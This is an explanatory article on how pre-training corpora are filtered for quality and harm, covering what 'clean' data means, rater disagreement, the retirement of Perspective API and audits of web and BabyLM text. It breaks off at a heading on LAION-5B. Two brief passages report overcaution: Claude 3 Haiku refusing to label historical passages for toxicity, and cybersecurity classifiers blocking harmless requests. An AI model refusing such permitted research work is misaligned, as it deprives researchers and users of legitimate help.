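# Whether clean training data is achievable, and whose perspectives dataset curators represent or omit

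## How is pre-training data gathered and filtered?

Pre-training data is the large, general collection of text or images from which an AI model first learns. Much of the data for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, comes from the public web, which includes pornography, abuse and fraud. Developers therefore filter the collection before training on it, and people often call the result "clean" data. There is disagreement about whether anyone can produce such data, and about whose writing and opinions remain after filtering.

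During pre-training, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, calls the result "a massive token prediction machine". Anything the model learns about grammar, chemistry or Portuguese during pre-training comes from these predictions. Most facts appear only rarely in ordinary writing, so developers use a great deal of it.

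Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's open model, Beam, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were distinct and the rest repeats. Someone reading 250 tokens a minute, without sleep, would need more than 100,000 years to get through the distinct part, so software has to do the sorting, though people can look at samples.

### One page's way through the process

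In a hypothetical example, a nurse at a small sexual-health clinic writes 800 words on how to use a condom and when to get tested, and posts them on a page of the clinic's website that has a menu down the side and a cookie notice at the bottom.

First a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to reach the page. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) both list the company's own crawler as well as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that a small nonprofit has kept since 2008. Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to, so it may never visit the clinic's site. Baack found that it also deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive so that researchers can study it. Whoever builds a training corpus from the archive is responsible for cleaning it.

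Those builders mostly use similar processes. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on one such process, describes the core design of existing ones as "largely homogeneous", though the order of the steps varies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) explains that filtering for FineWeb, an open corpus that many developers reuse, starts by checking the page's address against a blocklist of websites. If the clinic's domain is on a list of adult sites by mistake, the software removes every page on it without reading the text.

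Text extraction then removes the menu and the cookie notice from the clinic's page and keeps the 800 words. A small classifier estimates which language they are in. This step can discard most of a crawl. In the web collection that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines, 28.2 per cent of the tokens remained after a filter for English. The clinic's page is in plain English, so it passes. The next filters check it against a list of banned words and a set of rules about length and repetition.

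Curators then remove duplicates, though some do this earlier. The usual technique, MinHash, splits each document into short overlapping runs of words, condenses these into a signature and compares signatures across documents. If forty other clinics have copied the nurse's leaflet, one copy should remain.

A harm filter then screens for sexual, hateful or otherwise unwanted material. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model for English and Chinese, reports using a classifier for "policy-prohibited data" at roughly this stage. After that, a quality filter scores the remaining material and discards what scores lowest.

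After filtering, developers decide how often the model trains on each kind of text that remains. English web pages supplied 35 per cent of Beam's training tokens, computer code slightly more, scientific and technical material about 24 per cent, and web pages in all other languages combined 5 per cent. Reflection also repeated the English pages that its classifier ranked highest, up to about twice each.

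Deduplication and filtering remove most of the text collected. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English portion of these held 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced it to 47.0 trillion, simple rules to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier to 6.7 trillion, or about one token in fifteen. The share kept varies between corpora. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that, of the Common Crawl pages that pass language identification, FineWeb keeps 33.2 per cent and C4, an older corpus, keeps 46.8 per cent.

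Most of this filtering aims to remove junk and repetition, with harm a secondary concern, and even removing junk doesn't always help. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that models that were large enough and trained for long enough predicted text better when trained on unfiltered text than on filtered versions. This result doesn't show how filtering affects the models' behavior.

### How the filters work

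The crudest filter is a word list. C4 used a public one with the candid name "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene and Otherwise Bad Words", and a single listed word was enough to remove a page. ELMOD, a German model that *From Data to Device* (2026) describes, uses the same list more gently: its filter computes the share of profane words in a text and removes the text only when that share passes a limit. Suppose the nurse uses a listed anatomical word three times in 800. The C4 rule deletes her page. A limit of one word in a hundred would spare it. (The real list's effect on real pages is a subject of its own, for a later section.)

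Simple rules filter pages without regard to meaning. A rule might discard any page that has fewer than fifty words, an implausibly long average word length, or too many symbols. Such rules need little compute and catch a lot of rubbish, but they also wrongly discard text that merely looks odd, such as a page of equations. Reflection checked the standard set of rules against mathematics, code and science pages it had selected by other means, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each group.

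A classifier learns its rule from examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the usual recipe for a quality filter. A curator picks a small set of texts to stand for good writing, and how curators pick them matters a great deal. Software turns each of those texts, and an equal number of ordinary web pages, into a list of numbers that roughly captures its content, then fits a formula that tells the two groups apart. Every page in the crawl gets a score between 0 and 1, and the curator keeps the top slice. For an ideal classifier the score of a page *x* is

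s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is how probable such a page is among the chosen texts and p_web(x) how probable it is in the crawl. If pages like the nurse's are three times as common among the chosen texts as in the crawl, hers scores 0.75. If they are equally common, it scores 0.5.

Because of the denominator, a page can score well by being unlike the rest of the web as much as by being like the chosen texts. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on increasingly strict selections. The models generally did better on a school-science test, but they sometimes predicted the chosen texts worse than models trained on unfiltered data. Selecting for "quality" in this sense therefore tends to improve test results, but a high score is only a loose sign that a page resembles good writing. A harm classifier can work the same way, with examples of harmful text in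 place of the good ones.

The newer method uses a large language model to rate documents. Running such a model on billions of pages would cost too much, so developers have it rate a sample and then train a small, fast classifier to predict its ratings. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that a large model graded documents for Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, on their educational value and toxicity. For a Turkish model, developers calibrated the instructions so that gambling and adult content would always get a quality rating of zero, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026). The "quality" rating therefore includes a judgement about morals, or at least about subject matter.

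Quality classifiers can disagree sharply. Reflection assembled a small, deliberately difficult set of documents with human judgments of their quality. The set included some "well-written documents on taboo subject matter", a category that could include the clinic's page. Reflection then measured how often each classifier ranked a good document above a bad one; random guessing would score 0.5. The widely used classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two open corpora, scored 0.65 and 0.52. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Reflection also chose the documents and the standard of quality.

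Many later corpora reuse filtering rules from C4 and from Gopher, a 2021 model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open Swiss model, explains that for some of its datasets the developers run shared checks of their own and otherwise keep "the publisher's filtering decisions". Anyone whose list or classifier other people reuse is therefore, in practice, also a curator.

### Thresholds and errors

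A classifier gives each document a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which documents are removed. For the first version of Apertus, the developers scored toxicity in nine languages and marked a 95 per cent threshold as the start of the high-risk range (*Apertus*, 2025).

Suppose a filter for sexual content gives the clinic's page a score of 0.66 and a pornographic advertisement in coy language 0.62. With a threshold of 0.60, the filter removes both pages, and the loss of the clinic's page is a false positive, meaning a harmless document was removed. With a threshold of 0.70, it keeps both, and the advertisement is a false negative, meaning a harmful document was kept. A threshold of 0.64 is worse, because the filter then removes the clinic's page and keeps the advertisement. Since no threshold sorts both pages correctly, moving it only trades one kind of error for the other,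 and improving the result requires a better classifier.

Small error rates also affect many documents when a collection is large. A filter that wrongly removed one in every thousand harmless documents would delete close to 100 million from a collection the size of Reflection's, which has 97 billion.

### Post-training and output filters

Filtering before pre-training is one of three places where developers try to control what a model does, and public arguments often mix them up.

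A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, for instance on people's rankings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant and refuses certain requests. This post-training changes the model's behaviour, but the model was still trained on whatever was in the corpus.

The last place to filter is around the finished model, where separate classifiers check conversations and block some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two models with the same weights but different safeguards. Fable, the public version, blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless uses. Each of these false positives deprives a user of one answer, and the developer can soon adjust the safeguard, whereas correcting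 a false positive in the corpus requires training the model again.

Pre-training filters and the classifiers built to check conversations also apply different standards. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits both and includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that none of the pre-training filters flagged but two of the conversation classifiers labelled unsafe.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

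Developers publish much more about filtering for quality than about filtering for harm. Reflection is among the more open of them. It publishes the number of tokens lost at each stage, and even the error rates of the software that discards badly scanned pages. Its blank-page detector, for example, wrongly removes 0.06 per cent of good pages. But it covers harm in a single paragraph, which says that Reflection filtered "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It adds that future filtering will include detection "for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's did not. The paragraph does not define the unwanted content or give a threshold, an amount removed or an error rate, so readers cannot tell how often the filter would mistake a page like the nurse's for pornography.

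The largest companies give less detail. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 at least mentioned "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". More detail would be useful, because OpenAI also lists the composition of the pre-training data among the things that made Astra better aligned. In its section on training data, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't say what the classifiers look for.

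European law requires slightly more. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the official template calls for a narrative description of how they removed illegal content, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The description can be short, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files), which doesn't confirm that it used any of them on Astra.

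Fuller disclosure is possible. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. For usefulness, it gave an A+ to the Swiss model Apertus and the models of the French company Pleias, and a D+ to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The grades cover the whole summary, including copyright, so they are only a rough guide to openness about filtering. The group could not find summaries for another 46 models that appear to need one.

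Developers publish too little for outsiders to check a claim to have clean data, and the claim combines three separate questions. Can anyone define "clean" in a way that others would accept, so that the nurse and a cautious parent agree about her page? If so, is there a filter that detects what the definition excludes without too many false positives? And is a model trained on the remaining data safer? A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, so a developer might agree on a definition and build an excellent filter, and still end up with a model that behaves no better than before.

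## What does "clean" mean, and do people agree on it?

The nurse uses "clean" to mean accurate, while the cautious parent uses it to mean not about sex. They could argue about whether the nurse's page belongs in a clean corpus without noticing this difference. Developers use the word in both senses and several others.

### Seven senses of the word

People want at least seven things from a clean corpus. Each row of this table ends with an invented document that would fail that row's test but could pass all the others.

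| A clean corpus is... | So curators try to remove... | A document that fails only this test |
|---|---|---|
| lawful | pirated copies, illegal images | a pirated grammar textbook |
| non-toxic | abuse, hatred, obscenity | a correct but foul-mouthed review of a vacuum cleaner |
| accurate | false statements | a courteous page claiming that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon |
| well written | spam, garbled or careless text | a sound tip for fixing a boiler, in terrible spelling |
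| free of personal data | names, addresses, phone numbers | a parish newsletter with members' phone numbers |
| free of machine-generated text | the output of other models | a chatbot's correct summary of the rules of chess |
| free of dangerous knowledge | help with causing mass harm | a published paper on making a virus spread more easily |

A valuable document can fail several of these tests. Suppose a woman writes on a charity's website about the uncle who abused her when she was nine. Her account is true and carefully written, but it describes sexual acts, quotes his threats and names him. A toxicity classifier would probably rate it as highly toxic because of the threats, a filter for sexual content would probably remove it, and privacy software would delete the name. A curator who wants accurate text about how abuse happens should keep it.

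Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, ran into this problem at the AI company Cohere. They wrote short "trigger phrases" typical of racist or nationalist rhetoric, then had a language model estimate how likely each phrase was to follow the opening of each document. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views. Eleven colleagues read samples from the highest-scoring documents and judged 9.4 per cent of them harmful. Another 5.9 per cent either discussed hateful views without sharing them, as an encyclopaedia entry on racism does, or argued against them, and 83 per cent were simply harmless. So for every eight harmful documents, the method picked out about five that had the same subject and a different attitude. (The final cut-off removed a smaller group, 3.7 per cent of the corpus, so the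 mix there may differ.)

Fixing one problem can also create another. Replacing real names with invented ones protects people's privacy but makes the text slightly false. A quality filter that favours polished prose will tend to favour chatbot-written text, because it contains few spelling mistakes.

### Clean for what?

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that nothing is dirty in itself. Shoes, for example, are dirty on the dining table but not on the floor. She popularized the definition of dirt as "matter out of place", which means that calling something dirty assumes a system for where things belong. If that holds for data, a corpus can only be judged clean for a particular purpose. Insults are dirt in a corpus for a children's reading app, but researchers who study hate speech need them, which is why Common Crawl leaves them in.

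In *Against Cleaning*, a chapter of *Debates in the Digital Humanities* (2019), Katie Rawson and Trevor Muñoz make a similar argument from experience. They wanted to use the New York Public Library's collection of old restaurant menus, which volunteers had typed up, to study topics such as the effect of wartime rationing. One list had fifteen versions of "potatoes au gratin", differing in capitals, punctuation and word order, and they set about merging each such group into a single entry. But their software also grouped orange juice and orange sherbet under "orange". Brands and place names mattered to their questions, so they kept having to look up the names of oysters. They came to think they were building a second dataset, with its own definition of a "dish", rather than correcting the library's. Whether a variant was an error or information depended on the question they were asking.

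Their remedy was to leave the transcriptions alone and build an index, a separate set of labels that point to the transcriptions. Someone interested in nutrition or fish species can then build a different index over the same menus. Curators of a training corpus can do something similar by attaching scores to documents instead of deleting them. Other developers can then make different choices, and outsiders can see what each choice removes. But a developer eventually has to train the model on a document or leave it out, so labels only postpone the decision.

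Lisa Gitelman's collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (2013) argues that people decide what to record and how before anyone cleans the data. Even an unfiltered web crawl is selective, because the crawler favours sites that many others link to.

Another difficulty is that "clean" describes and evaluates at once. Philosophers call such concepts "thick". Bernard Williams, who made the term standard in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), gave "treachery" and "courage" as examples. Someone who calls an act treacherous reports that it broke someone's trust and also condemns it. "Toxic" and "quality" are thick too, and philosophers disagree about whether the description in such words can be separated from the evaluation. If it can, a curator can publish the description ("no page here contains any of these 400 words") and leave others to judge whether that's a good thing. If it can't,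 nobody can apply the word to new cases without some grasp of the values behind it, and no list of features can replace that grasp. A word list fits the first view well enough, but toxicity seems to fit the second, because people who try to define it usually use other thick words, such as "rude".

The best objection to this view is that some material belongs in no training corpus, whatever its purpose. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, every copy wrongs the child again, and they are unnecessary for training a general-purpose model. Lists of stolen card numbers are another case. The objection shows that "relative to a purpose" does not mean "a matter of taste". It is weaker against Douglas's claim, since child-protection bodies lawfully hold abuse images to make the digital fingerprints that identify copies, so even here it matters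 where the material is kept. People who all want the images removed can still disagree about a survivor's account, a judge's ruling, or a leaflet that teaches school staff the warning signs, all of which share a vocabulary with criminal material. Every defensible standard excludes some material, but whether to exclude a much larger amount depends on what the corpus is for.

### Old books and newspapers

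Historical text can be clean in some senses but not others. A nineteenth-century newspaper is out of copyright, so it is among the most clearly lawful training data, and it contains no AI-generated text. It may also assume that women can't reason and that empires benefit the people they rule. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an open collection whose public-domain part consists of periodicals and books at least 80 years old. Its developers had to build or adapt separate tools to handle scanning errors, personal data and toxicity.

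In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) first tried a ready-made toxicity classifier trained on modern web text. It gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 both to an old newspaper's account of a drunken man who attacked his mother with a razor and to verses from Deuteronomy that forbid the Israelites to eat animals that died naturally or to boil a young goat in its mother's milk. These verses are purity laws, of the kind Douglas devoted a chapter to, and a filter based on this classifier would have removed them. A French passage about inscriptions on church bells scored 0.97. It was full of capital letters, which seemed to raise scores, and of accents that scanning software had garbled. Word lists do no better on this material. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to an animal.

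Arnett and colleagues therefore built their own classifier. People labelled only 15 passages, sampled from old US newspapers. The researchers used these to write instructions for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which then labelled two million passages in nine languages. They had also tried Claude 3 Haiku, which tended to refuse or score too high, and GPT-3.5, which tended to score too low. Llama gave each passage five scores from 0 to 3, one for violence and one each for prejudice about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A small, fast classifier called Celadon was trained on about 640,000 of these labelled passages. On a measure that allows for the rarity of high scores, it matched Llama 70 to 75 per cent of the time. This measures only agreement with Llama, and 15 American passages are weak evidence that a human reader would give the same scores as Llama in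 Polish or Latin.

A passage stays as it is if its five marks add up to 3 or less, unless one of them is a 3. In that case, or if the total is between 4 and 6, Llama writes a content warning for it. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage.

In one of the 15 passages, a newspaper predicts that white politicians will keep a Black candidate for Congress in Virginia out of his seat. The passage contains a slur. The annotators gave it a 3 for racial bias because it discusses how the system will exclude him, which is also why a historian would want it. With no other marks, it would stay in the corpus with a warning, which seems sensible. But no mark can exceed 3, so marks in two categories can never add up to 7, the total at which a passage gets rewritten. A passage that preaches racial hatred and calls for killing, with no marks in other categories, therefore totals at most 6 and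 stays, while a milder one with marks of 2, 2, 2 and 1 gets rewritten.

Rewriting a passage makes it less toxic, but the result is machine-generated text that the newspaper never printed. When Llama rewrote a text that contained only hatred, it produced one that opposed the hatred, so the corpus can make a Victorian newspaper seem more enlightened than it was. Arnett and colleagues knew about this trade-off and set lenient thresholds because they considered over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction. They expected other users to choose differently.

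### How far raters disagree

Curators might hope to settle borderline cases by asking people to judge them. Several studies have done this, mostly with text the researchers chose because it was contentious.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 social media posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The raters also answered questions about their own beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive. This was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of −0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Conservative politics had a correlation of −0.37. The rater's race mattered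 less. Black and white raters largely agreed on these openly prejudiced posts, with average offensiveness ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

The groups didn't differ detectably over how offensive the posts in African American English were, which surprised Sap and colleagues. Raters with traditional values found the swearing somewhat more offensive, but the correlation was 0.25, which explains about 6 per cent of the variation. When 173 people rated a larger set of 571 posts, conservatives rated those in African American English as both more offensive and more racist. These results suggest that a curator who balances raters by race alone could still get an unbalanced panel. However, the sample of 641 was 85 per cent white and rated only 15 hand-picked posts.

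The DICES dataset has far more ratings of each item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States and dropped 19 for careless work. The remaining 104 each rated all 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater ticked any item on a list of concerns. Just over 60 per cent of the ratings were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure. Google's safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority on 34 per cent of them, including 30 per cent where the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe. These figures wouldn't carry over to ordinary web pages, because the researchers had deliberately filled about half of the sample with conversations already labelled unsafe. Still, a filter trained on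 the experts' labels would remove a good deal that most of these raters would let through.

Researchers often sum up agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement they observe and D_e the disagreement they would expect if raters answered by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 0.24 for DICES and 0.27 for a large collection of toxicity ratings, so DICES raters disagreed about three-quarters as much as they would have by chance. Images do no better. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, from raters in 30 demographic groups, and also found a reliability of 0.24.

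Such low figures can arise without society having split into camps. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that most items in DICES are not polarised, although many in the toxicity collection and in Sap and colleagues' data are. Demographic details also poorly predicted how someone would rate a DICES conversation, and people of the same age, sex and race disagreed with one another.

These studies mostly asked Americans. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries, who came to a research website to see how their judgements compared with other people's and with an AI system's. The volunteers rated 600 items, half of them possible hate speech and half everyday actions that people might or might not find acceptable. The researchers averaged each group's ratings and correlated the averages with the datasets' existing labels. For the hate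 speech dataset, the correlation was 0.70 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.39 for people from a group of African and Islamic countries. The researchers concluded that datasets and models mostly match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

Some of that gap probably comes from the number of ratings. English-speaking countries supplied 4,025 hate speech ratings for 300 items, or about thirteen each, while the African and Islamic countries supplied 234, fewer than one each. An average of thirteen ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it will correlate better with a label even if the two groups think alike. The number of ratings can't easily explain everything, though. People whose native language wasn't English gave more than three ratings per item, and their correlation was still only 0.46, against 0.70 for native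 speakers. The pattern also has exceptions. On everyday actions, GPT-4 matched people from Confucian countries as closely as people from English-speaking ones.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from people who belonged to the group a text was about with ratings from people who didn't. Outsiders rated text about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The paper suggests that Americans have become especially alert to harm against these groups and so overestimate it. If so, a panel of well-meaning outsiders could delete writing that the people it concerns find harmless.

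### The end of Perspective API

For years, much of the field used someone else's panel instead of choosing its own. Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It closes on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with moving to another. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers had used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61.

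Perspective defines a toxic comment almost entirely in thick words, as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to raters let a comment count as toxic for being rude or for driving people away, though the definition requires both. Toxic text also doesn't reliably drive people away. In one experiment they cite, hiding toxic posts made social media users spend less time on the site. Perspective scores text without its context and uses only the first 501 characters. In one comparison, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

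Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's raters were, so it is hard to establish whose judgement the tool reflects. Sap and colleagues found that its scores for prejudiced posts correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), but they called this a pilot, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In Santy and colleagues' data, its scores matched nearly everyone's ratings weakly, and white raters' slightly less than those of Black, Asian or Latino raters. The evidence of a Western slant is therefore weaker for Perspective than for the hate speech dataset.

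Researchers knew about many of these faults. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which presents a widely used set of tests known as HELM, acknowledges that it gives no more precise definition of toxicity. It chose Perspective over newer tools because others had examined Perspective's limitations thoroughly. That would have been reasonable if the tool had stayed the same, but Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent. A developer who scored the same text with both versions could therefore have reported that its toxicity had nearly halved. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity ranking.

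Perspective's toxicity scores are therefore comparable only if someone scored all the texts at about the same time, and from January nobody will be able to score new text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a replacement on the same snippets to see how its scores differ, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for a model released in 2027.

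Older results also need care because, if a developer uses Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it, the grade can't show what the tool misses or what it removed by mistake.

The replacements have their own problems. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on data Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open models from Meta and Google, judge text against a written policy, so whoever writes the policy decides what they flag. Hartmann and colleagues advise using open models with fixed versions, and human labels where possible.

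### Keeping the disagreement

Most datasets turn several ratings into one label by majority vote or by averaging. Sap, Santy and Hartmann and their colleagues all argue for keeping the separate ratings. A classifier can then learn to predict what share of people, or of each group, would object to a document, instead of a single verdict. A score of 0.4 would mean that about four people in ten would object, which is more definite than anything Perspective's scores have meant.

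Not every disagreement between raters reflects a difference in views. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorted a small set of disagreements by cause. Some were mistakes. In others, both answers were correct, or the raters had disagreed on an earlier question and the later difference followed from that. Only the remaining disagreements could be real clashes of views. Sorting took so much labour that the researchers did it for only a fraction of their data.

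The main obstacle to rating a whole corpus is labour. Rating each of Reflection's 97 billion documents as thoroughly as DICES rated its conversations would take about ten trillion ratings, and the median DICES rating took two minutes. So a classifier has to predict what people would say about nearly every document, based on a rated sample that may look nothing like the document in question. Its predictions will be worst for small groups. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) predicts ratings by racial group, but it leaves out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander raters because there were too few ratings from them. Sap and colleagues' results also suggest that race is a poor stand-in for belief.

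Even with perfect predictions, the curator would still have to choose a rule for what to remove. Suppose 100 people rate the nurse's page, 20 of them strictly religious. Twelve of those 20 would remove it, as would eight of the other 80. A curator who follows the majority would keep the page, because only 20 per cent of all raters object. A curator who protects minorities by removing whatever most members of any group find unacceptable would delete it, and would delete more pages the more groups they recognised.

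## How much harmful content survives filtering?

Even after a curator defines harmful content and decides how to handle borderline cases, software has to apply those decisions to every document, and it makes mistakes.

In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 2 per cent, or 20,000, are harmful. A filter catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the other 980,000. It removes 18,000 harmful documents and 9,800 harmless ones, leaving 2,000 harmful documents, about 0.2 per cent of what remains. The share of harmful documents falls about tenfold, but more than a third of the removed documents are harmless.

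The curator can make the filter stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold. The error rates in this table are invented too, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly removed | Harmful left | Harmful share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 15,000 (75%) | 1,960 (0.2%) | 5,000 | 0.51% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,800 (1%) | 2,000 | 0.21% |
| Strict | 19,400 (97%) | 49,000 (5%) | 600 | 0.06% |

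Moving the filter from its lenient to its middle setting removes between two and three harmless documents for each extra harmful one caught. Moving it from middle to strict removes 28 for each extra harmful one, because the harmful documents that remain by then are the ones that look most like harmless ones.

The cost also depends on how common the harmful material was to begin with. If π is the contamination rate before filtering, R the share of harmful documents that the filter catches (its recall) and F the share of harmless ones it wrongly removes, then the share of removals that are correct (its precision) is

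precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At the middle setting, the filter's precision is 65 per cent. If only ten of the million documents were harmful, the same filter would catch nine of them but also remove about 10,000 harmless documents, so its precision would drop below 0.1 per cent.

### Audits of web text

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent audit of this kind. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a long prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The prompt separates "toxic" pages, which promote or contain harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it neutrally. The nurse's page on condoms would be topical. The study covers only English.

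| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological (such as misinformation) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic: any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical: any of these | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

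C4 has much less toxic sexual content than the raw crawl, as one might expect, since it deletes any page containing a word on a list of rude words. It is no better than the raw crawl on hate and misinformation. Overall, FineWeb is barely less toxic than the raw crawl. Since it discards about two-thirds of the pages that pass language identification, its filters seem to remove toxic and harmless pages at roughly the same rate. Quality filters also delete many shopping pages, so all other content, harmful or not, makes up a larger share of what remains.

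These figures depend on GPT-4o's labels. Mendu and colleagues checked those labels against 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. For toxic pages overall, precision was 0.87 and recall 0.79. Recall was only 0.61 for hate and violence and 0.57 for ideological harm. GPT-4o's precision on self-inflicted harm was 0.59, so FineWeb's surprising 1.6 per cent may contain many false alarms. Perspective API had a recall of 0.51 on the same pages.

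A reader might want to correct the headline figure for these errors. If a labeller flags a share q of pages, then

q = πR + (1 − π)F, so π = (q − F) / (R − F)

For FineWeb, the share of pages flagged (q) is 0.039 and the share of harmful pages that GPT-4o catches (R) is 0.79. The share of ordinary harmless pages it wrongly flags (F) is unknown, and the 491 pages can't be used to estimate it because they were deliberately full of difficult material. If GPT-4o never flags a harmless page, the true rate of harmful pages is 4.9 per cent. If it flags 1 harmless page in 100, the rate is 3.7 per cent, and if it flags 3 in 100, the rate is 1.2 per cent. With a million pages, the sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labeller. The audit therefore supports only a rough range of one to five per cent.

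### A corpus meant for children

Another way to get clean text is to start with wholesome sources. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, asks entrants to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. Its standard corpus contains speech to young children, children's stories, an encyclopaedia in simple English, film subtitles and recorded conversations.

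Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran toxicity and hate-speech classifiers over the 2023 version of the BabyLM corpus. The classifiers labelled 3.12 per cent of its sentences toxic and 0.55 per cent hateful, against 0.95 and 0.34 per cent in a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. Because the corpus was supposed to suit children, the researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences to check whether the classifiers were oversensitive. They concluded that the vast majority were toxic and that some were crudely racist or sexual. One of their three printed examples contains a racial slur, but "cause they don't want to look like morons too" is much milder.

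Those percentages count sentences, whereas Mendu and colleagues counted pages, so the figures don't show that BabyLM is about as dirty as the raw web. If the 3.12 per cent were scattered at random, about four in five documents of fifty sentences would contain at least one toxic sentence. But toxic sentences probably cluster, perhaps in the film subtitles and the adults' conversations.

The organisers, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), announced a detoxified edition of the corpus in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, citing this audit and earlier evidence that models trained on the corpus could produce hate speech. The competition was then in its fourth year, and many researchers had already trained models on this small, public corpus. This raises doubt that anyone has carefully examined corpora a hundred thousand times larger.

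### Abuse images in LAION-5B

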